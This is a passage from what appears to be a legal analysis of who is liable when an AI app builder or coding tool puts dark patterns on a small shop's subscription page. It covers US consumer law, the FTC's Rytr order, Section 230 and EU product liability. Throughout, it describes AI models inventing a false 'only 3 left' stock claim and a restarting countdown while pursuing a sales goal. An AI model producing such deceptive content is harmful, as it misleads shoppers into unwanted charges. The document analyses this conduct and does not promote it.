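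The shop's owners gave the coding tool a one-sentence prompt, liked the result and published it. They have no shell companies and no emails about a "shady world". The FTC could still get an order against them, and refunds if the page violated ROSCA. Penalties would be harder to obtain, at least for the first few weeks.

Even then, the owners would have left some evidence. The tool probably stores their requests, which could serve much the same purpose as internal emails. A request to "make it harder to leave" would be strong evidence of knowledge, while "optimised for conversion" is weak evidence because any honest business wants more sales. An owner also could not easily claim ignorance after reading the model's warning about a pre-ticked renewal box, like the one ChatGPT gave about a newsletter box, and publishing the box anyway.

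An owner can also learn about the problem after publishing the page, because customers will complain that they never wanted a year's subscription and some will dispute the charge with their bank. An owner who has answered 20 complaints without changing the page is in a much worse position than one who has received none. Owners who publish without checking have some protection from penalties at first, but they lose it as complaints arrive.

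The civil penalty test also covers knowledge that the circumstances "fairly imply". ROSCA is more than 15 years old and the Amazon settlement was widely reported, so a court might expect anyone selling subscriptions to know the basic requirements. It would find it harder to infer that the owners knew about a line of code that neither could read.

Forming a company would not necessarily protect the two owners. Courts allow the FTC to obtain an order against individuals who took part in the unlawful practice or had authority to control it, which normally covers both owners of a two-person business. To get refunds from them personally, the FTC would usually also have to show that they knew about the practice or were recklessly indifferent to it. Publishing a page without testing it looks more like carelessness than recklessness, but ignoring many complaints could count as reckless.

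The FTC is unlikely to sue a shop this small. It brings a limited number of subscription cases, and its case against Amazon was only the third in which it had obtained a civil penalty under ROSCA. A state prosecutor or a private lawyer is more likely to sue.

### The click-to-cancel rule

In October 2024, the FTC tried to strengthen the federal rules with its click-to-cancel rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The rule would also have banned misrepresenting any material fact when selling a subscription, so it would have covered a fake countdown on the shop's page. The FTC could then have sought refunds over the countdown without first winning an administrative case.

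The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit vacated the rule on 8 July 2025, a few days before its main requirements were due to apply. McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the FTC had not carried out the required preliminary regulatory analysis. Agencies must do this for rules with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, and the FTC had at first estimated a smaller effect. The judges objected to the procedure and did not decide whether the FTC could adopt such a rule.

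Their decision revived the original 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans. In these plans, the seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. The rule therefore cannot be used against the shop.

The FTC restarted the rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comments before any draft exists. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the FTC even asked whether a new rule is necessary. Comments were due by 13 April. According to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), the FTC could then propose a new rule, propose specific amendments or do nothing.

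The Next Web's June report on Genesis Tech, *FTC shuts down $250 million subscription scam network*, described the rulemaking process as still under way, with the FTC relying on the older statutes in the meantime. Before adopting any new rule, the FTC would need to publish a draft, take another round of comments and do the analysis it skipped last time.

### State consumer law

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices. Most of these laws let customers sue the shop, which neither Section 5 nor ROSCA does.

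California's Unfair Competition Law partly fills the gap left by the federal knowledge requirement. State and local prosecutors can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proving intent or knowledge, so the theoretical maximum for 300 customers is $750,000. Breaching another law, such as ROSCA, can count as a violation. Alameda County, which includes Oakland, has joined the case against Uber, according to MLex's *US FTC, states file second amended ROSCA complaint against Uber* (2026).

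California also has an Automatic Renewal Law, which requires businesses to get consent to the renewal terms and provide an easy online way to cancel. If a business sends goods under a renewing subscription without the required consent, the customer may keep them as a gift, so a shop that posts coffee every month could lose both the coffee and the payment for it. Businesses that comply in good faith have a defence against civil remedies, but owners who had never heard of the law would struggle to show they had tried to comply.

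Contract terms may still limit private claims. A consumer filed a proposed class action over Uber One on 1 October 2026, and Levine notes that companies in such cases often ask the court to send each customer to individual arbitration. Few people would go through arbitration for $108. A small shop is less likely to have an arbitration clause, although a coding tool might have included one if it also wrote the shop's terms of use.

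### California's test of effect

California's privacy regulations directly address dark patterns that nobody intended. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has applied the regulations in their current form since 1 January 2026, and they define an interface as a dark pattern if it has "the effect of substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". "Dark patterns aren't about intent, they're about effect," said Michael Macko, who runs the agency's enforcement division, in a statement reproduced by Deceptive Patterns.

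That slightly overstates the rule. The current text no longer contains the phrase "regardless of a business's intent", which ACM quoted in 2023. It now makes intent "a factor to be considered", though not a decisive one. An interface is still a dark pattern if the business did not intend the effect but knows about it and does not fix it. The owners' lack of intent might therefore help them a little until they receive the first complaint, but not much after that.

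The regulations include an example much like the shop's countdown, in which a clock appears beside a consent choice with a false warning that a discount is limited. They also require symmetry between choices, so a "yes" button can't be larger or brighter than the "no" button. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

These rules apply only to privacy choices, such as agreeing to the sale of personal data or opting out of it. Consumer law covers the same fake clock when it appears beside a subscription price. The privacy law also exempts most small businesses. It applies to companies that meet any of these tests: they have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million; they buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or they earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. The two-person shop would normally be exempt, although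 a popular site with advertising trackers could reach the 100,000 threshold sooner than its owners expect.

### Todd Snyder and the vendor's tool

In May 2025 the CPPA rejected an excuse that came close to blaming the software. The menswear retailer Todd Snyder had used a third party's privacy software on its website, and for 40 days from late 2023 the tool for opting out of the sale or sharing of personal data did not work properly. The company agreed to pay $345,178, according to Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Agency Continues Enforcement Spree with Todd Snyder Settlement*.

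The agency alleged that Todd Snyder would have known about the fault if it had monitored its website. According to Inside Privacy's *Clothing Retailer Todd Snyder, Inc. Settles CPPA Allegations*, the company had relied on outside privacy tools without learning their limits or checking that they worked. Macko said that "the buck stops with the businesses that use them", a remark National Law Review also reports.

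The same criticism applies almost exactly to the shop's owners, who relied on an outside product without knowing its limitations and could have discovered the problem by reloading the page. If anything, their excuse is weaker than Todd Snyder's, because Todd Snyder had bought software meant to help it comply with the law, while they had asked for more sales.

The decision is a settlement, so no court has tested the agency's reasoning. It also concerns privacy requests at a company much larger than our shop. It shows how one regulator treats reliance on a vendor, but it does not bind anyone who enforces Section 5 or ROSCA.

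### California's ban on the "autonomous AI" defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also bars the excuse in general terms. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which applies when a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm and the defendant "developed, modified, or used" that system. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 316*, the defendant may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The wording covers all three companies behind the shop's page: the model developer, the tool provider that built on the model, and the shop that used the tool.

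The law rules out a defence for which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no successful examples. The committee's only example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own incorrect advice about a bereavement fare. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger 812 Canadian dollars.

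AB 316 does not create a new claim or make an existing one easier to prove. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 expressly state that a defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

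If a Californian customer sues the shop for negligence, the owners cannot argue that nobody is responsible because the builder added the countdown on its own. They can still argue that the tool provider should bear part of the blame, and that a reasonable owner would not have expected a request for more sales to produce a fake countdown. That last argument will become less convincing as more people learn that coding tools do this.

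The ban is less relevant to lawsuits by public authorities. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits an injured customer better than a prosecutor, and a California statute would not normally determine the defences to a federal claim under Section 5. The FTC also has little need for the ban, because a business can violate Section 5 without intending to.

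## United States: when the supplier of a tool answers for a customer's deception

The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, is the closest the agency has come to penalising a company for deceptive text that its AI tool wrote for customers. The agency obtained a settlement in December 2024 and cancelled it a year later. Its reasons for cancelling are the best available guide to whether it would pursue the provider of the tool used to make the two-person shop's page.

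### The Rytr case

Rytr's assistant had 43 "use cases", such as emails, product descriptions and story plots. From April 2021 one of them was "Testimonial & Review". The user entered a product name or a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool returned up to three drafts to copy. Unlimited output cost $29 a month.

The FTC's *Complaint*, made public in September 2024, alleged that the tool invented details. Someone who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. A review of a roofing company began "I am a roofer by trade". Such details would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them.

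Some subscribers generated so many reviews that it is hard to find an innocent explanation. Twenty-four each generated more than 10,000. One generated over 83,000 for moving and packing services, and another generated over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A subscriber who signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

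The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception and that offering the service was an unfair practice. Under the first theory, someone who gives others the means to deceive consumers also violates Section 5. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported the case, stressing that the tool did not prompt users for any information about their experience with the product. Consumer Reports (2024) also urged the FTC to approve the settlement, calling the injury to consumers foreseeable.

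The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose. Rytr had already withdrawn its review generator, paid nothing and did not admit the allegations. The ban was narrow, and similar wording would not cover an app builder that happens to invent testimonials while filling a page.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) dates the cancellation to 22 December 2025. The FTC reported a 2–0 vote. Rytr consented to the cancellation, so nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping the order.

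Both dissenters emphasised that the complaint did not identify a single Rytr review that anybody had posted. A case about the shop's page would not have this gap, because the page is online and customers have paid through it.

### Supplying the means to deceive

The theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held it responsible because it had given the retailers the means to defraud their customers.

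The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognised "at least three situations" in which the theory may apply, and found that Rytr's conduct fitted none of them. A coding tool comes closer to fitting them in some respects.

#### Deceptive marketing material

A supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material that they use on consumers. The Commission's example is *Regina* (1963), in which a supplier gave retailers a misleading list price that they repeated to shoppers.

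This theory is the best argument against the company that sold the shop its coding tool. On its own, the tool generated "only 3 left", a sales claim ready to show to customers. In a 1999 case against Shell Oil, the FTC said the theory was meant for cases where the "originator of the unlawful material" does not deal directly with consumers, as is usual for an app builder.

The Commission rejected the same argument in Rytr, saying the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material. That is a strange reading, since the complaint's unfairness charge alleges that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". Holyoak (2024) gave a better reason in the other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She argued that the drafts were not Rytr's own misrepresentations, because users chose the tone, decided whether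 the review would be favourable, and could revise it before posting.

A tool provider would make the same argument about the shop, saying that it sells a general tool and that its customer looks at a preview and decides what to publish. This is a good argument for the stock claim, because the shop's owners can see the number and only they know whether it is true. It is much weaker for the countdown, which restarts because of code the owners cannot read, so they can hardly be said to have adopted a falsehood they could not see.

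The reply also depends on how the finished page reaches the public. Rytr's users had to copy a draft and post it on another website. An app builder that publishes and hosts the page itself takes part in distributing it as well as drafting it.

The FTC might not need the means-and-instrumentalities theory for invented testimonials. Its 2024 rule on fake reviews makes it unlawful for a business to "write, create, or sell" a testimonial from someone who does not exist. It is untested whether a company "creates" a testimonial when its software writes one for a customer.

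#### An inherently deceptive product

In *Gellman* (1961), the defendants sold punch boards, a device that shops used to run illegal lotteries. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson accepted that the FTC can prohibit a product whose only reasonable use is to help someone break Section 5. The complaint against Rytr claimed that its review tool had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. Ferguson said he might have supported the complaint if that had been true, but he thought it plainly wasn't, because an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft.

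An app builder has far more legitimate uses than a review generator, so a case against the whole product would fail, but a case against one component might succeed. Suppose the builder offers a ready-made countdown that always restarts when the page reloads and cannot be connected to a real deadline. It is hard to think of an honest use for such a countdown. The provider would answer that it is one small part of a useful product, and the Rytr order does not indicate how finely a court should divide a product.

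#### Knowledge of unlawful use

A supplier of an ordinary product can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to violate Section 5. In *Waltham Watch* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that used the mark to mislead people about who made the company's clocks. The court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing.

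Publishing the countdown breaks Section 5 whether or not the shop's owners meant to deceive anyone, so their lack of intent would not protect the provider. The provider's liability depends on what it knew about their page.

### What the provider has reason to know

"Reason to know" is a lower standard than actual knowledge, and Ferguson's dissent is inconsistent about which one applies. He first states the rule as "knows, or has reason to know", but concludes that the government must show the defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's violation. The wording of the 2025 order, "actual or constructive knowledge", adopts the lower standard.

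The Commission applied it strictly. Rytr's records showed that the subscriber had generated 83,000 reviews, but the Commission found this insufficient because the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that people were publishing the reviews or using them unlawfully. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that several of these users' drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

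Published error rates would not meet that standard. Chen and colleagues found a dark pattern in 55.8% of components, so a provider can tell that the problem is common, but not that this shop's page breaks the law. A recent test of the provider's own tool that counted only false statements would be better evidence.

Suppose a builder hosts 10,000 subscription pages, checks a random 500 and finds a restarting countdown on 40. It can expect about 800 such pages in total, though it doesn't know which shops run the other 760. A pencil maker also knows that some people write lies with its pencils, but the builder could find the pages by searching its own code, possibly in an afternoon. I expect a court would be less lenient with a supplier that could identify the deceptive pages so easily and chose not to, but the Rytr order does not establish this.

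Complaints from users or shoppers are stronger evidence because they identify a page. If someone reports that a shop's countdown clock restarts on every visit, the provider has actual knowledge of the problem at that shop. After 50 such reports about shops with the same code, the provider would find it difficult to argue that it didn't expect the problem in another shop using that code.

Ferguson cites *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court decision that could help the FTC once the provider has such knowledge. LeadClick ran a network of marketers who advertised weight-loss products through fake news sites. The court held that a company is liable for such marketers' deception if it knows about the deception and either takes part in it directly or has the authority to control it and lets it continue. A provider that hosts the page can normally disable the countdown, but one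 that only exported the code cannot, although it could stop the tool from producing more of them.

### Is it unfair to supply the tool?

The FTC can charge a supplier with unfairness even if its customer made the false statement. It has to show substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

The Commission found that the Rytr complaint failed to establish injury because it contained no facts showing that the drafts had harmed anyone or were likely to. It also found that the complaint did not account for the benefits of quick, detailed drafts. Holyoak used the dog shampoo review as an example: a customer who reads the invented line about reduced shedding may remember that their own dog is shedding more, and add this to an honest review. That kind of use seems unlikely to explain 83,000 reviews of moving companies.

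Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision to mean that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness authority. In the shop example, the customers' unwanted charges would be that evidence, and the provider may serve thousands of similar shops.

The result would then depend largely on how the FTC described the practice. A charge against selling an app builder would probably fail, because the benefits to small businesses are very large. But continuing to supply a countdown that the provider knows is false has almost no benefits to weigh against the harm.

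The most useful court decision for the FTC here is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), which concerned Qchex, software that let users create and send cheques drawn on any account whose details they entered. Qchex did little to verify that the account was theirs, and fraudsters used it to draw cheques worth more than $400 million. The company argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the company had caused it too. The company had created and delivered the cheques, and kept doing so after many complaints.

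Like Neovi's service, a coding tool produces the thing that does the harm. But the fraud in *Neovi* was flagrant and the company had received very specific warnings, so the decision helps most against a provider that has ignored complaints.

Even if the FTC won, the provider might not have to pay much. For a first violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC can usually get only an order to change the tool, plus refunds through a slow administrative process. ROSCA makes refunds easier to get, but it applies to whoever charges the consumer, which here is the shop. However, a provider that breaks the order can face a penalty for each violation.

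### Website designer or pencil maker?

Ferguson compared Rytr with the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers" and other products that someone could use to create a false advertisement. He also argued that the majority's theory would threaten free speech by letting the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it.

According to FTC guidance on internet advertising, last edited in January 2024, website designers and advertising agencies may be liable if they help prepare or distribute deceptive advertising, or know about the deceptive claims. They must review the evidence behind a claim and "may not simply rely on an advertiser's assurance". For agencies, the FTC considers how far they participated and whether they knew or should have known that the advertisement was deceptive.

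The app builder did the same work for the client that a human designer would have done. Under this guidance, a human designer who put "only 3 left" on the page without asking about the stock would have a serious problem, because the designer would have written the claim and could not point to an assurance from the client.

| | Pencil maker | Website designer | App builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the wording and layout | No | Often | Usually |
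| Sees the page before publication | No | Yes | Its software does; its staff usually don't |
| Can ask the client for evidence | No | Yes | Yes, if the software asks |
| Learns that a particular page is deceptive | Hardly ever | Often while working on it | After a complaint or a scan |

The builder's participation is much closer to a designer's than to that of a pencil or Word, because the builder can add sentences that the customer did not think of. A pencil never does this, and Word normally doesn't. The provider's knowledge falls somewhere between that of a designer and that of a company that makes writing tools, because no employee reads most of the pages. The provider could have its software ask "How many do you have in stock?" before writing a stock claim, which is roughly what the guidance expects of a designer.

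The comparison works less well for Cursor, whose users are programmers who review the code, and for a model developer that only sells access to its model. The model may have written the words, but its developer did not choose the template, deal with the shop or see the page. A company that both trained the model and sells the builder has the same legal exposure as any other company selling a builder.

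The guidance is informal advice that predates app builders of this kind, and the FTC could decide that it covers only human designers, but it would need a reason. The agency does not accept automation as an excuse from the business that publishes a page, and it is not obvious why a supplier that has automated a designer's job should be treated like a company that sells stationery.

### How far the Rytr order binds anyone

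The order releases Rytr from its settlement, but the Commission's reading of Section 5 does not bind courts. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. They can still find the Commission's reasoning persuasive, and a tool provider's lawyers would certainly quote it. Holyoak had complained that settlements let the FTC advance theories that judges never test, but no court reviewed either the original settlement or the decision to cancel it.

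A later Commission could return to the earlier view if it explained the change. The last reversal came after only about a year, which suggests that a provider should not build a product around the current view. The order also leaves room for a change because its list of situations is open-ended and most of its criticism concerns facts missing from one complaint. For now, Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) predicts that the agency will concentrate on whoever publishes the fake reviews, not on the technology.

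State attorneys general are not bound by the Rytr order either. Under many state consumer laws, including Massachusetts's, courts should be guided by the FTC's interpretations of federal law. The Rytr order therefore has some influence, but so do *Regina*, *Waltham Watch* and *Neovi*.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses when AI companies themselves violate Section 5 by deceiving people. The comment period ran until 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

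In its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, the FTC is mainly concerned that companies may deceive consumers by distorting their systems' output for undisclosed ideological ends. But according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the theory extends to "undisclosed ideological or other objectives" that conflict with what users reasonably expect.

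A hidden sales target in a system prompt might be such an objective. If a shop owner asks for a plain, honest product page and the provider has secretly told the model to "Maximize conversion rate", the tool serves a goal the owner did not choose. The two-person shop is a poor test of this because its owners asked for conversions. With a hidden target, the person deceived would be the owner, who used the tool, not the shopper, who never dealt with it.

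The proposal is more favorable to providers when a model invents facts. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would distinguish deliberate steering from "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations. Hallucinations would not in themselves raise concerns under Section 5, though misleading customers about how often they happen might. A provider could call an invented "only 3 left" message a hallucination, but this would be less convincing if it had told the model in the system prompt to create urgency, or had known about the problem for a year and had an inexpensive fix.

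Providers that instruct their models to avoid dark patterns probably face little risk under the proposal. Not inventing a stock figure makes a model's output more accurate, and the provider can avoid most of the remaining risk by telling customers about the instruction prominently. Arnold & Porter note that an inconspicuous line in the terms of service may not be enough.

The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides state laws that require AI companies to deceive consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the proposal as saying that such a law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. A state law requiring coding tools to leave out fake countdowns would hardly fit that description. The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the whole proposal, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, goes beyond Section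 5 and cannot displace state AI laws without Congress. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so even a final version would carry limited legal weight.

### Promises about the tool

These difficulties don't arise when a provider makes a false claim about its own product. The provider itself has misled its customer, so the FTC can bring an ordinary deception case. Ferguson supported such a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", on the same day he dissented in Rytr. The 2025 order cites the DoNotPay case as an example of what the FTC will continue to do.

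The FTC's case against accessiBe is the closest to one involving an AI coding tool. The company sold a plug-in that used AI to make websites accessible to people with disabilities, and claimed it could make any website comply with the WCAG, the standard accessibility guidelines. The FTC alleged that the plug-in failed to fix basic elements such as menus, headings and images. In a settlement announced in January 2025 and finalised that April, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making such claims without evidence.

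An app builder that advertises "legally compliant checkout pages" is making a similar promise. If its pages regularly include countdowns that restart, the FTC would compare the advertisement with the output. It would not have to prove that the provider knew about any particular shop, or decide who wrote the countdown. Chen and colleagues' method could supply the evidence if researchers tested the actual product and counted legal breaches.

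Claims about error rates carry the same risk. In April 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when testing showed 53% accuracy on general content. In September 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries to hospitals, over what the state called probably inaccurate claims of a very low hallucination rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. A provider that claims its tool rarely produces dark patterns therefore needs evidence to support the claim. If it accurately reports a high rate instead, the FTC gains some evidence that the provider knew about the problem.

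This route penalizes a provider only for what it promised about its tool, so a provider can avoid liability under it by promising less. Any refunds would normally go to the shops that bought the tool, not to the customer who paid for eleven unwanted months.

### Aiding a deception under state law

State law often makes people liable for someone else's wrong if they know that the conduct is wrongful and substantially assist or encourage it, which is the usual common-law rule Ferguson quotes in his dissent. Writing the whole sales page is surely substantial assistance. Knowledge is harder to prove, and the standard is stricter than under the FTC's theory because "reason to know" is generally not enough.

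Liability under California's Unfair Competition Law requires personal participation in the unlawful practice and control over it. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a consumer sued Visa over illegal lottery mailings by merchants who accepted its cards. The court rejected the claim because Visa had played no part in preparing or sending the mailings. A model developer could make a similar argument. An app builder would have more trouble because its software prepared the page, and still more if it also hosts the page, but it could argue that the page's owners controlled what went online.

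A state prosecutor who could show that the provider ignored complaints for months would have a decent case under either approach. The first customer's complaint about the first page would, on its own, be little evidence that the provider knew of any deception.

### Does Section 230 protect text that a model wrote?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. It blocks many state-law claims and can be a defence against FTC claims. A tool provider would want to argue that the shop's page is information provided by the shop.

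The law's definitions make that difficult. A company is itself an "information content provider" if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection for content if it contributes materially to what makes that content unlawful. The site had required people looking for housing to state their sex and sexual orientation, and the court denied it protection for those questions and for how it used the answers. In *LeadClick*, the court refused protection to the marketing network because it had helped develop the deceptive material.

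Under that test, a provider whose model invented the claim "only 3 left" contributed the unlawful part of the page. The provider would be much safer if the owners had typed the claim themselves and the tool had only chosen a font. The provider's best argument that the page was the owners' work is that they asked for conversions, but that vague request contained nothing false.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 might not protect content an AI system generates. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have said it doesn't. These statements don't bind courts, and no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question.

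A host has more protection in the US than in the EU for content that really comes from the customer. Under the DSA, a host that receives a sufficiently clear notice about the countdown must act or risk losing its exemption, whereas US courts have generally held that notice does not remove Section 230 protection. If the owners had written the restarting countdown themselves, the provider could leave the page up after 20 complaints and still have a defence.

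## Product liability for code that misleads consumers

Product liability is a maker's duty to compensate people harmed by a defect in its product. The injured person can normally claim without having bought the product or proving that the maker was careless. This would greatly help a customer with a claim against the tool provider behind the two-person shop's page. The customer would not have to argue that the provider was a trader under the UCPD, and nobody would have to show that it knew about the countdown, which is a major difficulty in an FTC case.

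From 9 December 2026, the EU's product liability rules clearly cover software, including AI. But they will rarely help the customer who paid €108 for months they did not want, because product liability in both the EU and the US is mainly for injured people and damaged property, and normally excludes purely financial losses.

### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, so an app builder that people use through a browser counts as a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old law covered software. The new directive also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

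The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and this division is somewhat hard to apply to a coding tool that changes every week. An existing tool counts as a new product only after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change to its performance or purpose that increases the danger and that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, but a routine update would not.

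Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished by August. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

The German Bundestag was due to vote on its bill on 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release welcoming the law, confirms that it passed. The Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). At least four national parliaments have therefore approved a law. The number may be higher, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also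 aiming for the autumn.

In a country that misses the deadline, a customer cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, which may or may not be enough to treat software as a product.

### The tool, the site and the model

The coding tool is the easiest of the three to classify because it is software made by the tool provider. Any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim, so a shopper can claim even if they have never heard of the builder. A shop that is a company cannot, and its owners could claim only for harm to themselves, their data or property that they use at least partly in private life.

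The generated site is less clearly a product. The directive excludes information, and recital 13 gives the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The words "only 3 left" are presumably information. A countdown that runs in the visitor's browser is closer to software, which the same recital describes as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old law. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

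If the site is a product, the shop may well be its manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who has a product designed, puts their own name on it or makes it for their own use. The owners could then be strictly liable for injuries caused by code that neither of them can read. The tool provider, which developed the site's code, could still be liable as a manufacturer too.

The model is best described as a component, which the directive defines as any item, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. If a defect in the model makes the builder defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the tool provider or the model developer. How the two companies divide the cost depends on their contracts and national law.

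The model developer has a defence if the problem comes from the finished product's design or from instructions the product's maker gave the developer. A system prompt full of sales targets would support that defence. The defence would be less convincing if the model also invented deadlines without such a prompt. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models often produced dark patterns under the baseline prompt.

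Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A tool provider that builds on an exempt model is solely liable for the model's defects. A model is not exempt just because anyone can download it, since the exemption depends on the model's licence and on whether the developer released it as part of their business.

### A false countdown is not unsafe in the relevant sense

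Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Recital 30 explains that the test is safety, not fitness for use. A kettle that gives its owner an electric shock is defective, but a kettle is not defective just because it takes ten minutes to boil.

The countdown on the shop's page is dishonest, but it doesn't endanger anyone's health or property. A customer probably can't show that the builder's output is defective just because the law prohibits false deadlines. Article 7 refers to the safety that the law requires, and the UCPD, which bans them, protects consumers' economic interests.

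If a generated page does endanger someone's health, the directive is fairly favourable to the claimant. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer in the terms of service about possible errors would not protect the provider. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm it causes. A tool provider therefore could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had told the model to add the harmful feature.

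A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software still within its control. Most app builders run on the provider's servers, so the provider could rarely use this defence for the tool itself.

A defence also exists for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. It is hard to argue for manipulative design, because researchers have already published experiments on dark patterns in AI-written pages. The defence may not be available in Finland, since Covington (2025), in an overview updated in August 2026, notes that the Finnish draft omits it.

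### Getting at the evidence

A shopper sees only the finished page, while the system prompt, the owners' request, the provider's test results and any earlier complaints are on other parties' servers. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile a new document from scattered records.

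The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 contains several shortcuts:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
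- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Under Recital 48, which lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make the last presumption easier to use there.

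These rules would be very useful to the shop's customers, who could demand the builder's system prompt and its internal tests for fake countdowns. But their claim still fails, because no presumption changes which kinds of damage count.

### Why the unwanted subscription falls outside

Article 6 limits compensation to three types of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Recital 24 excludes "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" unless they accompany one of these types of damage.

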